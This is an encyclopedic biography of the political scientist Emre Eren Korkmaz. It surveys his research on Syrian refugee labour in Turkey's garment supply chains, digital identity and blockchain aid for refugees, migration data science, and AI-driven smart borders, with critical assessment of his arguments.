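# Emre Eren Korkmaz: academic career and work on labour, migration, digital technology and AI

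## Education, academic posts and early research on refugee labour

Emre Eren Korkmaz is a Turkish political scientist who studies migration, labour and digital technology. He worked as a trade union officer before he became an academic, took his doctorate at Istanbul University in 2016 and then moved to the University of Oxford. There he wrote first about Syrian refugees in Turkey's garment industry and later about the technologies that states and companies use on migrants. He published a book on these technologies around the start of 2024.

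### Education and posts

Korkmaz was a union officer in the Turkish textile sector from 2010 to 2014, according to *Dr Korkmaz joins IMI from Istanbul Kemerburgaz University*, the International Migration Institute's notice of his arrival at Oxford. During those years he also wrote a master's thesis in Turkish Studies at Sabancı University in Istanbul, *Globalization, global labor movement and transnational solidarity campaigns* (2013). It compares three campaigns in which Turkish unions worked with foreign unions and NGOs against multinational companies and their suppliers: at the parcel carrier UPS, the leather-goods maker DESA and Novamed, a firm in the chemical sector. He covered the same campaigns in *Building Coalitions for Transnational Trade Union Solidarity*, a *Global Labour Journal* article. The thesis also deals with the codes of conduct that multinationals impose on their suppliers,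 which are important in his later work on refugees.

Korkmaz was a research assistant in international relations at Istanbul Kemerburgaz University in 2014 and 2015. He received his doctorate in the same field in 2016, according to the page *Emre Eren Korkmaz* from Oxford's Centre on Migration, Policy and Society (COMPAS). His dissertation was about Turkish immigrants in German trade unions and works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in dealings with management. *The Public Sphere of the Migrant*, an article in Turkish on the same subject, explains that these places interest political scientists because migrants share a public sphere there with native colleagues and take part in its democratic procedures. For *How do Turkey-origin immigrant workers in Germany represent themselves through trade unions* (2021), Korkmaz used surveys, interviews and focus groups he conducted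 in the Ruhr between November 2015 and January 2016. He concluded that unions and works councils matter for integration, and that the unions did harm by keeping their "German, white and male" character.

Korkmaz held a Newton International Fellowship, which is a research grant. The *Newton International Fellowship Awards 2016*, published by the British Academy, the UK's national body for the humanities and social sciences, lists him with £96,833.96 for a project on Turkish migrants in European trade unions. In announcing a later round, the British Academy (2018) described the scheme as two years at a UK institution for early-career researchers from overseas. COMPAS describes Korkmaz as a former "British Academy Fellow", which refers to this grant and not to the honour of being elected a Fellow, which the Academy gives to established scholars.

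The grant paid for his postdoctoral post at the International Migration Institute (IMI), which was part of the Oxford Department of International Development (ODID), so the "IMI post" and the "ODID fellowship" in his biographies are the same job. BSR's *Emre Eren Korkmaz*, a speaker's biography for a 2017 business conference, lists him at IMI from 2016 and states that St Edmund Hall, an Oxford college, had recently made him a junior research fellow.

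His Newton project extended the German research to the UK and the Netherlands. It started from the idea that unions are among the first organisations in which immigrants and native workers make decisions together. Korkmaz qualified this idea in *The engagement of migrant workers into the local economy*, an interview with The New European during his fellowship years. He thought unions had played this role in the 1960s and 1970s but had lost much of their importance for immigrants as membership fell and immigrants built strong associations of their own.

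After the fellowship he became departmental lecturer on the MSc in Migration Studies, in Oxford's School of Anthropology & Museum Ethnography. He was teaching there by January 2023, when a University of Oxford podcast listing, *Emre Korkmaz*, gave his title as lecturer in migration. COMPAS and the School's *Dr Emre Eren Korkmaz* both list him as a research affiliate. *Emre Eren Korkmaz* on The Org, a business directory and so a weaker source than a university's own page, also lists a research position at the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology, studying controls on movement during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a consultancy he founded in March 2020.

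No reliable source confirms that Korkmaz has held a post at Yeditepe University in Istanbul. The E. E. Korkmaz who works there on machine learning is Emin Erkan Korkmaz, a computer engineer, according to the university.

### Temporary protection and the work permit

Alongside the union project, Korkmaz studied Syrians in Turkey's clothing factories. Syrians began arriving in large numbers in 2011, and by early 2017 Turkey hosted about 3.2 million of them. Turkey has signed the UN refugee conventions but recognises only people from Europe as full refugees. Syrians instead receive temporary protection, which officially covers them until they settle in a safe third country.

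For years, temporary protection gave Syrian refugees no legal way to take a job. Since January 2016, those who have been under it for six months have been able to work with a permit. Korkmaz lists the conditions in *Now is the time for a strategy to employ Syrian refugees* (2018), a report for the Fair Wear Foundation, which works with clothing brands on conditions in their suppliers' factories. The employer must apply for the permit, the job must pay at least the minimum wage, refugees may make up no more than a tenth of the workforce, and they can work only in the city where the state has registered them. The registration rule shut many people out of Istanbul, the largest centre of the clothing trade, where the official Syrian population was already 557,000. The authorities turned down nearly every request to re-register there. Korkmaz thought they did so mainly to avoid angering local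 voters before the coming elections.

Few employers applied for permits. By the end of 2016, Turkey had issued 13,298 permits to Syrians, only about 2,000 of them for industrial jobs. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights network, has estimated the number of Syrians in the garment industry alone at 250,000 to 400,000. In 2018, Korkmaz put the share of Syrian textile workers without a permit at 98 per cent.

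### How subcontracting hides workers

A supply chain in this industry runs from a brand to its authorised suppliers, the factories it contracts with directly, and from them to smaller workshops that the brand may not know about. Korkmaz explains how the lower end of the chain works in *How do Syrian refugee workers challenge supply chain management* (2017), an IMI working paper. He defines informal work as the production of legal goods without declaring it to the authorities. In Turkish industry, the workplace is usually registered, but some of its workers are undeclared, with no right in practice to the minimum wage and no social security. He cites a 2013 estimate by Dogan and Palamutcu that the textile, garment and leather trades had almost a million informal workers in addition to a million formal ones.

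Most of the Turkish suppliers that brands authorise employ tens or hundreds of people, while a typical Bangladeshi plant employs thousands. Korkmaz gives the example of a factory with 200 workers that accepts an order large enough for 1,000 and relies on sub-suppliers for the rest of the labour. The brand's auditors visit the main factory, where they find registered staff and decent wages, but most of the clothes are made elsewhere. If a journalist then finds a Syrian child at a sewing machine in a sub-supplier's workshop, the brand can say that the workshop was unauthorised. According to Korkmaz, when reporters and NGOs exposed such suppliers, brands did classify them as unauthorised.

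He doubts that anyone in the business is really unaware of what is going on. Both sides know how many machines and workers a factory has and how many weeks it has been given, so either can work out whether it could have filled the order alone. A brand that asks for a living wage and an eight-hour day can also calculate what a garment made on those terms would cost and compare this with what it pays.

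### The Ethical Trading Initiative and the 2017 study

Korkmaz got access to this world through the Ethical Trading Initiative (ETI), a London-based alliance of brands, trade unions and NGOs whose corporate members include H&M, Marks & Spencer and Inditex, the owner of Zara. ETI's Turkey programme hired him as a consultant with the title of refugee-migrant specialist. He helped organise its meetings, advised on refugee employment and wrote for its blog. ETI's *Dr. Emre Eren Korkmaz* lists a September 2016 post on refugees and the Turkish legal system. Korkmaz reported on the ETI site that the programme formally opened in Istanbul on 29 November 2016, with money from the British government's Magna Carta Fund and from garment retailers. Five weeks earlier, the BBC's *Panorama* had broadcast an undercover film about refugees and children making clothes for well-known brands in Turkey.

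The working paper came out of these meetings. Korkmaz published it in March 2017 and presented it at an IMI seminar on 17 May (date from Oxford Talks' *Emre Eren Korkmaz*). He wanted to know why so few employers had applied for permits, and his evidence comes mostly from discussions that ETI organised among employers, brands and unions. Turkish unions met in Istanbul in August 2016, and the brands' social responsibility staff met in London in October. That month, senior managers from about 200 supplier factories also attended workshops in Izmir and Istanbul, where they talked for an hour in groups of ten and then reported back to everyone. At the November launch, all the parties took part in another 12 mixed groups. Korkmaz counts 34 group discussions in all. In December he added four interviews, with an employers' association, a union, an NGO and the labour ministry's directorate for foreign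 workers.

Every supplier said that it employed no Syrians but also called refugees the biggest problem in the industry. Korkmaz bases much of the paper on this apparent contradiction.

His explanation starts with how factories used to handle large orders. Before the Syrians came, nearly all the informal workers were Turkish citizens. A supplier with a deadline could take them from the workshops, register them for a few weeks to satisfy the law and the brand's code of conduct, and let them return to informal work once the order had gone out. Suppliers could not do this with Syrians, who could not register at all before 2016. After that, each Syrian worker needed a permit, which took a long time to get and cost 500 lira (about £100). Once the state had issued it, the employer could not quietly return the worker to the informal sector. Meanwhile, people in the trade had begun to say "Syrians"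 where they used to say "informal workers", a change Korkmaz calls the ethnicisation of the sector.

Korkmaz writes that the old collaboration between formal and informal firms has "broken down". This seems too strong, because by his own account the workshops kept filling orders, now with Syrian workers. The factories could no longer put their paperwork in order when someone checked, which left them at risk of being found out more than it disrupted production.

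The participants gave other reasons for not hiring Syrians legally, which Korkmaz groups as a "defensive approach". They said Syrians were only passing through on their way to Europe and would refuse formal jobs that might count against them later. They also said Syrians lacked skills and spoke no Turkish, so a factory would have to pay for training and Arabic-speaking staff. Korkmaz treats these claims as half-truths. Other studies had found that most Syrians preferred to stay in Turkey, legal routes to Europe hardly existed, and hundreds of thousands of people had already learned the work by doing it informally.

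Korkmaz is fairly critical of the unions, considering his background. Their officers accepted that refugees had rights but saw cheap Syrian labour as a threat to local wages, and he sums up the attitude behind their comments as "our workers and them". Turkish law also hindered the unions by requiring them to recruit 1 per cent of all workers in the industry, and then more than half of a workplace, before they could bargain there. Collective agreements covered only about 3 per cent of the sector. The unions could not enrol informal workers, so they had no Syrian members. Korkmaz found one exception in the leather and textile union Deriteks, which in January 2017 began to identify Syrians working informally in Istanbul's Tuzla district and recommend them to unionised firms, some of which agreed to hire them.

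The brands appeared the most willing to act, partly because they feared bad publicity. A few, including Inditex and H&M, had worked on the issue since 2014, and some openly invited their suppliers to hire Syrians. Suppliers complained that it was unfair for brands to audit them almost every week and demand higher standards while refusing to guarantee long-term orders, extend deadlines or stop pushing prices down. Suppliers have an interest in blaming their customers, but the brands' own staff said much the same in London. They said Turkey's advantage was its combination of quality, speed and low cost, and that losing any one of these would probably send orders to other countries.

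Korkmaz therefore expects little from permits alone. He recommends language lessons, skills courses and training in legal rights, but adds that years of such projects had brought only limited progress. Moving people out of informal work would take strict state enforcement and a change in how brands buy, because short deadlines and low prices push work down to the workshops. He also warns that clumsy pressure could backfire if brands responded by leaving Turkey.

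The study has limits, some of which he states himself. ETI did not design the meetings as research, and he attended them as one of its organisers, though he stayed out of the suppliers' discussions and wrote in his own name. The companies and associations on the programme's steering committee represented nearly 70 per cent of Turkey's textile and clothing exports, so the top of the supply chain was well covered, but most of the Syrians were at the bottom. More importantly, he lists no interviews or focus groups with Syrian workers. He asks readers to see refugees as "active agents" who change the industry around them, but relies on their employers, would-be employers and advocates for most of the evidence. He draws largely on other people's research to describe the networks through which Syrians found jobs. The paper does show fairly well how suppliers, unions and brands each justified doing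 so little. He returned to this point in a later article in Turkish, *Türkiye’de Tekstil Sanayisinin Sosyal Taraflarının Mülteci İşçilerin İstihdamına Bakışı*, on the industry's attitudes to refugee labour, in which all sides agreed that informal work was a problem but none showed much will to solve it.

### The 2018 report

Korkmaz had better evidence of what the workers themselves were doing by the time he wrote for the Fair Wear Foundation. In September 2017, Syrian, Turkish and Kurdish shoemakers working informally in Izmir went on strike together for nearly a week and won higher wages. He calls it one of the first joint labour struggles of Syrians and Turkish citizens. Syrians also raised their pay by moving to the workshop next door when it offered slightly more, which they could do because they had no contracts, and they told each other which employers were better. Wages were still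 very low, at about 1,000 to 1,100 lira a month for a man in textiles and 700 for a woman. In Izmir and Gaziantep it was not hard to find ten-year-olds making shoes for 13 hours a day.

In one case in the report, the foundation, a brand and a supplier had agreed to obtain permits for a group of Syrians, but all of them left the job before the process was over. Some moved abroad, and others turned the permit down because they would have lost their government aid. Korkmaz had called the employers' claim that refugees did not want formal work a partial truth. It was true of at least those who turned the permit down, for a reason the working paper does not discuss.

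His 2018 advice was more local and practical. In his view, general awareness-raising had achieved what it could, and anyone who wanted to place Syrians in legal jobs should begin with a particular city and supplier. In Gaziantep, the municipality, business associations and Syrian groups had worked together for years, and refugees could fill real labour shortages. In Izmir these groups had no such arrangement. Small workshops also needed a different approach from large factories. Because suppliers cannot hire refugees without vacancies, he argued that brands should reward those that took refugees on with steadier orders, which would let them plan ahead.

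The successes Korkmaz cites are small next to the problem. United Work, a Dutch-funded placement service, obtained permits for more than 900 refugees in about a year, a little under half of them in textiles and garments. The Dutch foreign ministry also funded Korkmaz's report. A project of the UN Development Programme and the Turkish retailer Koton gave sewing work to over 2,500 women, 800 of them Syrian, and paid them directly. Its revenue for 2017 was a little over 1.5 million lira, or roughly 600 lira per woman for the year, which is less than a Syrian woman earned in a month in an ordinary textile workshop.

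Later accounts of the industry describe much the same obstacles. *What's changed for Syrian refugees in Turkish garment supply chains* (2020) found that undeclared subcontracting still threatened brands' ability to identify vulnerable workers. *The joys of the few on the sweat and tears of many*, published by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), describes a garment industry that still relied heavily on informal production and cheap labour. In 2023, the International Trade Union Confederation ranked Turkey among the ten worst countries for working people.

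## Digital identity and migration data, 2018 to 2023

As Korkmaz finished his work on refugee labour, he began writing about the technologies that aid agencies, companies and states were testing on refugees. From 2018 to 2020 he was a research associate at Oxford's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs, according to a contributor note that the bookseller Abbey's reproduces.

His article "Blockchain for refugees: great hopes, deep concerns" came out on 24 January 2018. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, soon published long extracts as *Blockchain has potential to address some challenges faced by refugees* (2018). A blockchain is a record shared across many computers and designed so that past entries are hard to change. The technology was in the news because of speculation in cryptocurrencies, according to the opening paragraph on the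 International Migration Institute's site. Several pilot projects were also starting to use it for refugees.

### Paying aid through a blockchain

One of these projects was in Azraq, a refugee camp in Jordan. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, first registers a refugee and records biometrics such as fingerprints or iris patterns. Madianou (2019), in *The biometric assemblage*, describes this as the standard way of registering refugees and reports that UNHCR wanted all their data in one central registry by the end of 2019. UNHCR then gives the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, access to its biometric database.

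In the camp supermarket, refugees pay by looking into an iris scanner. The system compares the scan with UNHCR's records to confirm eligibility for aid, then checks the account balance. If there is enough money, it approves the purchase and prints a receipt. According to *IrisGuard, the World Food Programme, and the UN Refugee Agency*, a Science for the People article very critical of everyone involved, WFP introduced iris payments in Jordan in 2016, with financial services firms holding the balances. WFP then added a private blockchain, which only approved organisations can use, to record the payments. Karl Steinacker, a UNHCR official, wrote that the combination had saved WFP millions of dollars in bank fees.

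The refugee does not need to own the record, or even see it, for this to work. The proof of identity comes from UNHCR's database. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Blockchain for humanity* explains that a blockchain can also store and verify an identity but cannot create or authorise one, because that power remains with governments. This seriously limits what a blockchain can do for people whose own government does not recognise them.

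### The 2018 objections

Korkmaz accepted that blockchain could give refugees a digital identity (an electronic record they can use to prove who they are) and a secure way to receive aid or loans. He thought it could meet some basic needs of refugees, displaced people and stateless people, but called it "rash" to present the technology as a means of emancipation.

One of his reasons came from labour studies. Most refugees live in the global South where, like local people, they face unemployment, harsh conditions, an abundance of cheap labour and limits on the right to organise. A digital identity does not change any of these problems. He had reached a similar conclusion about work permits for Syrians in Turkey.

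He also warned that digital identities, bank accounts and mobile phones allow companies, donors, aid agencies and governments to track what people choose and want. He asked readers to consider why corporations were taking part, and criticised the projects as "top-down", saying their designers needed to listen to refugees first.

Later assessments support his doubts about the benefits. UNHCR's *Disruption and digital revolution for whom* (2020) found it unclear how far the hype matched real gains for refugees. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Web3 and communities at risk* (2022), a Cambridge report on blockchain-based services, concluded that companies and aid organisations were using refugees and other marginalised groups as test subjects without addressing the root causes of their problems. Failing to address root causes is a stronger objection to large promises than to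 a modest payment system. If WFP's system really saves millions in fees, it may be worth having even though it does nothing about unemployment.

UNHCR has continued to use blockchain, sending aid through it to people fleeing the war in Ukraine and again checking their identity with biometrics. According to Biometric Update's *UNHCR embraces blockchain, zero knowledge proofs to improve aid systems*, the agency recognised that digital identity carries particular risks for refugees and was considering zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing the data behind it.

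### Who controls a digital identity

Korkmaz's first edited book on these questions was *Digital Identity, Virtual Borders and Social Media: A Panacea for Migration Governance?* (2021). Edward Elgar Publishing's page for the book lists his introduction and six chapters, on subjects including digital identification, automated immigration decisions in the US and Canada, and smuggling between Afghanistan and Iran. He titled the introduction "Technology remains an area of political struggle". The book's view of technology is mixed. Rodríguez Dehli (2021), in *Book review*, notes that migrants use social media to share information about routes and to compare smugglers by their customer reviews. Rodríguez Dehli, a graduate of the Oxford master's course on which Korkmaz taught, praised the research but found the last chapter, on voters' attitudes to migration, slightly detached from the rest.

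Two of the chapters deal with identification. Margie Cheesman and Aiden Slavin write about self-sovereign identity, in which people hold their own credentials, typically on a phone, and decide who may see them. Supporters hope it will make refugees less dependent on states and help them gain recognition without traditional papers. The Governance Post's *A path to self-sovereign identity, data control and privacy in displacement camps* (2025) argues that control over their own data would restore some of refugees' autonomy and dignity, provided that the system is transparent and decentralised. Refugees in large camps are often afraid to give camp managers personal information because it might leak to the government they fled.

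Critics doubt that refugees would have this control. Biometric Update's *Digital IDs for refugees sound good* reports that it is unclear whether refugees own and manage their data in such systems, and raises doubts about consent to iris scans. Rodríguez Dehli draws from the book a warning that careless or profit-driven projects could deepen inequality and expose refugees' data to the authorities they are escaping. The Nansen passport, created in 1922, is a historical parallel. It used personal information to extend rights to refugees but eventually led to more control over them.

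Korkmaz returned to the subject in *New data sources and computational approaches on migration and human mobility* (Salah, Bircan and Korkmaz, 2022), which explains why companies would want refugees to have digital identities. Banks and mobile operators must verify who their customers are, so they cannot sell an account or a SIM card to someone with no identification. A paper card would solve that problem, but it stays with its holder, while other organisations can read a digital record. The digital record can also include vaccinations, diplomas and aid received.

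UN agencies and humanitarian organisations do the difficult work of collecting this information in the camps. They work on short projects and cannot afford the technical systems, so they pay banks, mobile operators and technology companies to supply them. According to Salah and colleagues, this gives the suppliers access to the data of millions of people and lets them help shape a new market. Donor countries could pay for aid organisations to build their own systems, but prefer not to.

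This goes well beyond the 2018 article, which only raised the question of corporate motives. However, the case study names no company or contract, so it shows how a supplier could exploit refugees' data but does not document a supplier doing so. Its evidence on consent is more concrete. When the UN collected biometrics from Rohingya refugees, many did not fully understand the forms or were afraid of what would happen if they refused. Self-sovereign identity has a similar problem, because refugees who need food may have little choice about sharing their data even if they hold it themselves.

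### Estimating migration from phone records

The chapter opens *Data Science for Migration and Mobility*, which Korkmaz edited with Albert Ali Salah, a computer scientist at Utrecht University, and the migration scholar Tuba Bircan. The book came out in November 2022 and has 19 articles by 48 academics. According to the British Academy, it is for migration scholars who lack computational skills and data scientists who do not know the questions migration researchers study.

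One of its chapters, *Leveraging Mobile Phone Data for Migration Flows* by Luca, Barlacchi and colleagues (2021), shows how to estimate movement from call detail records, which phone companies keep for billing. Each record contains coded identifiers for the caller and the person called, the time and length of the call, and the antennas that handled it, but not the conversation itself. Because researchers know where the antennas are, they can place a caller within about 100 metres in a city or a few kilometres in the countryside. In the chapter's example, one customer's calls through three antennas between 11:50 and 18:11 give a rough path for the day.

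Researchers identify migrants by comparing each phone customer's home location before and after an event. They typically infer the location from the antenna the phone uses most at night. Isaacman and colleagues did this for La Guajira, a region of Colombia where a long drought in 2014 drove people from their homes, especially in rural areas. Of the customers whose home location had changed, 90 per cent had moved to another municipality within the region and 10 per cent had gone elsewhere in Colombia.

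Such an estimate can mislead because, as Luca and colleagues warn, phone data may under-represent women, children and elderly people. Someone who buys a new SIM card after moving also appears in the data as two separate customers. Colombian records cannot show where people went if they left the country, which matters in a region that borders Venezuela. The finding that people moved only short distances may be correct, but only for phone users who stayed in Colombia.

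Researchers have used the same kind of data to study Syrians in Turkey. Türk Telekom released a year of records in which it marked customers as refugees if they had an identity number for refugees and foreigners, a Syrian passport or a special refugee tariff. It made the label deliberately imprecise to protect people, so some customers marked as refugees were not refugees. One team measured social integration by the share of refugees' calls that went to locals. Salah and colleagues write that some cities scored very low on such indicators in 2017 and that violence in 2018 "confirmed these insights", but a few events are weak evidence for that. A Syrian who phones a Turkish employer every day would also count as well integrated on this measure, even if their working conditions were poor.

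### The January 2023 podcast

Korkmaz discussed the book with the sociologist Christina Pao in The Migration Oxford Podcast's *Who Counts* (2023). He said he found some of the datasets and techniques fantastic, but he worried most about what governments would do with the results. He argued that many governments, if told that migrants are on their way, will try to stop them before they reach the border rather than build shelters or bring food, and that people may die as a result. He therefore wanted data scientists to work with migration scholars, because technical skill alone would not prevent harm.

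He named three problems with phone and social media records. They tend to over-represent young, male, educated and relatively wealthy migrants. They leave out much of a person's life, including the family discussions that often lead to a decision to move. Most of them belong to private companies, which are unaudited and unwilling to share them.

Interviews can fill some of these gaps. Salah and colleagues give the example of Jetson, a UNHCR project to predict migration caused by drought in Somalia. Its models failed until researchers interviewed people and learned to include the local price of goats. Goats would not survive the journey to the border, so families had to sell them before leaving.

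Consent was a harder problem. An interviewer can ask for permission, but Korkmaz did not know how anyone could ask migrants whose movements appear in satellite data. He rejected the idea of a "post consent society" and called for creative solutions but did not propose any. The editors had asked all the contributors to include a section on ethics because many readers would download only one chapter.

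He also warned against treating data as neutral. Poland had appeared hostile to refugees the year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine but welcomed them afterwards, so figures from the two years would lead to opposite conclusions. Charts showing tens of millions of people on the move could serve a political agenda instead of creating sympathy.

### Applied work and the earthquake study

Korkmaz also produced such tools and analyses himself. His consultancy, the Oxford Center for Technology and Development, is a private company. He founded it with the university's encouragement, according to his biography on the website of the B40 Network, a group of Balkan cities. The biography lists the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), the Red Cross Federation, the International Centre for Migration Policy Development and Facebook among the supporters of his research projects.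 He wrote a report on digital transformation in Turkish local government in 2019 and, with Facebook's support, a study of digital citizenship in Turkey in 2020.

With support from Istanbul Metropolitan Municipality and the EBRD, he managed a blockchain-based digital identity project and another that used big data to improve disadvantaged people's access to finance. Both resemble the schemes he had criticised in 2018. The biography gives no results and doesn't cover who would hold the data or whether people could refuse to take part, questions suggested by his own writings.

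In the podcast he gave a general reason for working with large datasets, though he did not mention the consultancy. He said quantitative analysis complements interviews and can also reveal the power of companies and governments to observe, influence and manage migration. The 2022 chapter takes a similar position, arguing that society should discuss and solve the risks of surveillance and bias before the technologies come into use, and that the effort will be worthwhile.

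His best-documented applied study is about the earthquakes that struck Turkey and Syria on 6 February 2023. Korkmaz, Bircan and Merih Angın of Koç University used a Meta dataset that compares how often businesses post on Facebook with how often they posted before a crisis. They released their first findings within two weeks. In November 2023, Korkmaz and Brittney Butler summarised the work in COMPAS's *Using Social Media's Data for Good*.

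The team found that nearly all economic activity stopped after the earthquakes and that public institutions were still struggling at the end of March. The data were available much sooner than official statistics, but they measure posting on Facebook, which is only a stand-in for economic activity. A shop without electricity, for example, may stop posting but keep selling. The article also puts Turkey's loss at roughly 10 per cent of GDP, or more than $100 billion, but does not explain how that figure could be derived from Facebook posts. CrisisReady (2023) also mapped changes in business activity after the earthquakes, but it used Facebook's own index, so its report is not an independent check.

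The researchers shared their analysis with UN agencies, the Red Crescent, charities and municipalities including Istanbul and Hatay. Korkmaz and Butler describe Meta's data as privacy-preserving and recommend more such partnerships. They do not discuss the corporate control of data that Korkmaz had criticised in the podcast ten months earlier. However, the study used aggregate figures on businesses, which carry less risk for individuals than the phone or iris records of refugees.

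## AI, smart borders and war, 2020 to 2026

Korkmaz seems to have written about AI and suppliers before he wrote about AI and borders. "How might artificial intelligence transform corporate sustainability policies?" appeared on 20 March 2018, two months after his article on blockchain. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Artificial intelligence can positively impact supply chain management* (2018) reprints long extracts from it without naming an author. The article is very probably his, because the Oxford Department of International Development lists it between two of his other articles and it deals with the brands, suppliers and unions he was studying at the time.

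The article predicts that multinationals will use AI to decide which suppliers get orders and how large those orders are. At present, a company may press a supplier for lower prices and faster delivery while its own sustainability department asks the same supplier to spend more on working conditions. An AI system with agreed rules could coordinate the departments and reward suppliers that treat workers well. For this to happen, someone would have to train the system on human and labour rights, and suppliers and unions would need a way to follow its decisions. Otherwise it might reproduce existing discrimination and make it look legitimate.

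Korkmaz's research in Turkey suggests that this was too hopeful. Auditors there visited the main factories but not the undeclared workshops, so an AI system that relied on their reports would reward the factories with the best paperwork. Poor coordination was also not the main problem, since the brands knew they depended on speed and low cost.

By the end of 2020 he had turned to smart borders, which use drones, sensors, biometrics, phone data and AI to detect and sort people, often before they arrive. His article for The Conversation that December was much more pessimistic than the one on suppliers. Suppliers and unions might negotiate over how a brand uses AI, but a refugee has almost no influence over a foreign government's border system.

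### Visa, asylum and resettlement decisions

The article reports that the EU, the US and Canada were investing in algorithms to automate decisions on visas, asylum and refugee resettlement. Korkmaz mostly discusses these algorithms together, although they do different things and can harm people in different ways.

Korkmaz's clearest example for visas is an algorithm the British Home Office used to sort applications. It relied partly on the applicant's nationality, which it scored by perceived risk. He expected this to entrench discrimination, since people from certain countries would face more suspicion whatever their own circumstances. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, forced the Home Office to suspend the system.

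In asylum cases, the software assesses a person's claim for protection or helps an official assess it. Korkmaz quotes the researcher Roxana Akhmetova, who warns of bias, system failure and stolen data, and points out that a wrongful refusal can lead to persecution. He adds that algorithms can absorb their creators' biases.

The best argument for automation is that officials are biased too. A program can apply the same rule to everyone, and an auditor can run thousands of test cases through it, which is impossible with an officer's intuition. The argument is fairly good for simple visa applications but weaker for asylum, where the decision often depends on one person's account of what happened to them and the applicant may be in danger before anyone finds a mistake.

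In *‘Smart’ borders and the surveillance of refugees*, an article for the magazine Red Pepper, Korkmaz discussed a lie detector called AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessment in Real-Time), which assesses travellers' credibility as they answer questions at a kiosk. He thought that making a claim to a machine could put asylum seekers under intense psychological pressure. He presented AVATAR as one of the systems Canada has used to process asylum applications since 2014, but the only use he documented was a test by the Canadian border agency in 2017. Even a test raises the question of how such a machine would judge truthful people who are frightened or traumatised.

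Korkmaz mentions resettlement only briefly and describes no harm specific to it. A resettlement algorithm usually recommends where to send a refugee based on details such as age, education and languages, and on how earlier refugees fared in different places. Kirk Bansak and colleagues tested one on past data from the US and Switzerland for a 2018 article in *Science*. They estimated that it would raise refugees' employment by roughly 40 to 70 per cent compared with existing practice. The gain is simulated, and employment figures don't measure pay or conditions, which Korkmaz's work in Turkey showed to be a serious omission. However, because these refugees have already been accepted, a poor recommendation could leave someone without a job or separate them from friends, but it would not send them back to a war.

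Korkmaz's objection about consent applies to all these systems. He distinguishes a signature on a form from "meaningful informed consent", which requires refugees to understand a system and be able to opt out of it. Even the staff who operate these technologies may lack the expertise to assess their ethical effects. Governments, agencies and companies spend years funding and building a system before any refugee encounters it, so he considers a right to refuse unrealistic by then.

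Consent is hard to apply as a standard at borders, because states do not ask ordinary travellers to agree to passport checks either. His objection is stronger when refugees must give their data to receive food or cash, and when the surveillance is secret. He argues that collecting data in this way would probably be a crime if the targets were citizens.

### Detecting people before they arrive

Most of the data for detection comes from drones, satellites, cameras, ground sensors, phones and social media. In the third chapter of *Smart Borders* (2024), Korkmaz describes two systems in Arizona. One, from the Israeli company Elbit, can detect people 7.5 miles from the border. The other uses laser-enhanced cameras from the American company Anduril to detect all movement within two miles, and AI to tell people from animals. Other software compares the live data with older records to predict where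 people will go. Border agencies use the results to decide whom to stop.

According to The Conversation article, US Customs and Border Protection also used thermal imaging, drones with facial recognition and fake mobile phone towers. With these tools, it could listen to migrants' conversations, try to identify their faces, check their social media accounts and locate them.

Korkmaz's main concern is that governments can detect people early enough to stop them before they reach the border and ask for asylum. In Red Pepper he also accuses the US and the EU of steering migrants into the most dangerous parts of the desert and the Mediterranean so that their deaths deter others. Surveillance on the easier routes plausibly pushes people onto deadlier ones, but he offers no evidence for the much more serious claim that governments want them to die. He wrote the article after 27 people drowned in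 the English Channel in November 2021. The day after the drownings, Priti Patel, then home secretary, spoke of a large "technology offer" that the UK had made to France.

Supporters of these systems can reply that the same equipment saves lives. A camera that can spot a person miles away in the desert can find someone who has run out of water, and a forecast of arrivals can help a town prepare beds. A lot depends on who receives the data, since a coastguard with a duty to rescue may act very differently from a patrol whose task is to prevent entry. Korkmaz does not expect governments to choose rescue. When he wrote in Red Pepper about the preparations that refugee data were supposed to help governments make, he put the word "necessary" in quotation marks and followed it with an exclamation mark.

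### The 2024 book

Korkmaz brought these arguments together in his first monograph. He had presented some of the theory in a seminar at Koç University in Istanbul, announced in GLODEM's *Surveillance Technologies in Migration Management/Border Security* (2022). Surveillance capitalism is Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economy in which firms profit by collecting data on people's behaviour and predicting it. She used the idea to explain how some Silicon Valley companies became global monopolies. Korkmaz argued that the model had since become a structural part of capitalism, with effects on migration and border control.

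Korkmaz's *Smart borders, digital identity and big data* (2024) has an introduction, four chapters and a conclusion. The introduction, "Canaries in the coal mine", compares migrants to the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Korkmaz had already written in Red Pepper that many surveillance tools that affect everyone are first tested on migrants. In The Conversation, he wrote that refugees' daily lives offer a glimpse of a future in which people have lost their political autonomy because of technology.

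Chapter 1 covers migration and surveillance capitalism, and chapter 2 covers data analysis. Both also discuss two dangers that Korkmaz returns to in the chapter on smart borders. One is that governments might use successful border technologies to monitor and steer the lives of whole societies, which he illustrates with trials of lie detectors. The other is that arms companies develop much of the technology, which brings them closer to tech firms and security agencies, militarises borders and contributes to preparations for war. He puts data analysis before smart borders because drones and sensors supply the live data that improve the predictions.

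Chapter 4 connects digital identity with surveillance capitalism and returns to Korkmaz's earlier concern that refugees' records give banks and technology companies access to a new market. In the conclusion, he asks "How can we resist?" According to *Smart Borders, Digital Identity & Big Data*, the University of Sheffield's announcement of a seminar on the book, Korkmaz argues that these technologies reproduce structural inequalities and give states and big technology companies extensive power over communities.

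Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism works quite well for social media companies that collect data on migrants and show them personalised advertisements, or for a bank that gains customers through a digital identity scheme. It works less well for Elbit's business in Arizona, which supplies a surveillance system to a government, as arms companies have long done, and does not need to sell predictions about migrants to advertisers. In that case, the theory adds little to the older idea of a military-industrial complex.

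Many technologies were used on the general public before they were used on migrants, which is also a problem for the image of the canary, since it implies the reverse. Phone companies kept call records to bill their customers long before researchers used them to trace migration, and social media firms built their advertising systems for the general public. Lie detectors at borders may be a better example, although Korkmaz presents their wider use as a risk, not as something that has already happened. Migrants may still get the harshest version of a technology, since they have the least power to refuse it, and this narrower claim is easier to defend than the one in the title.

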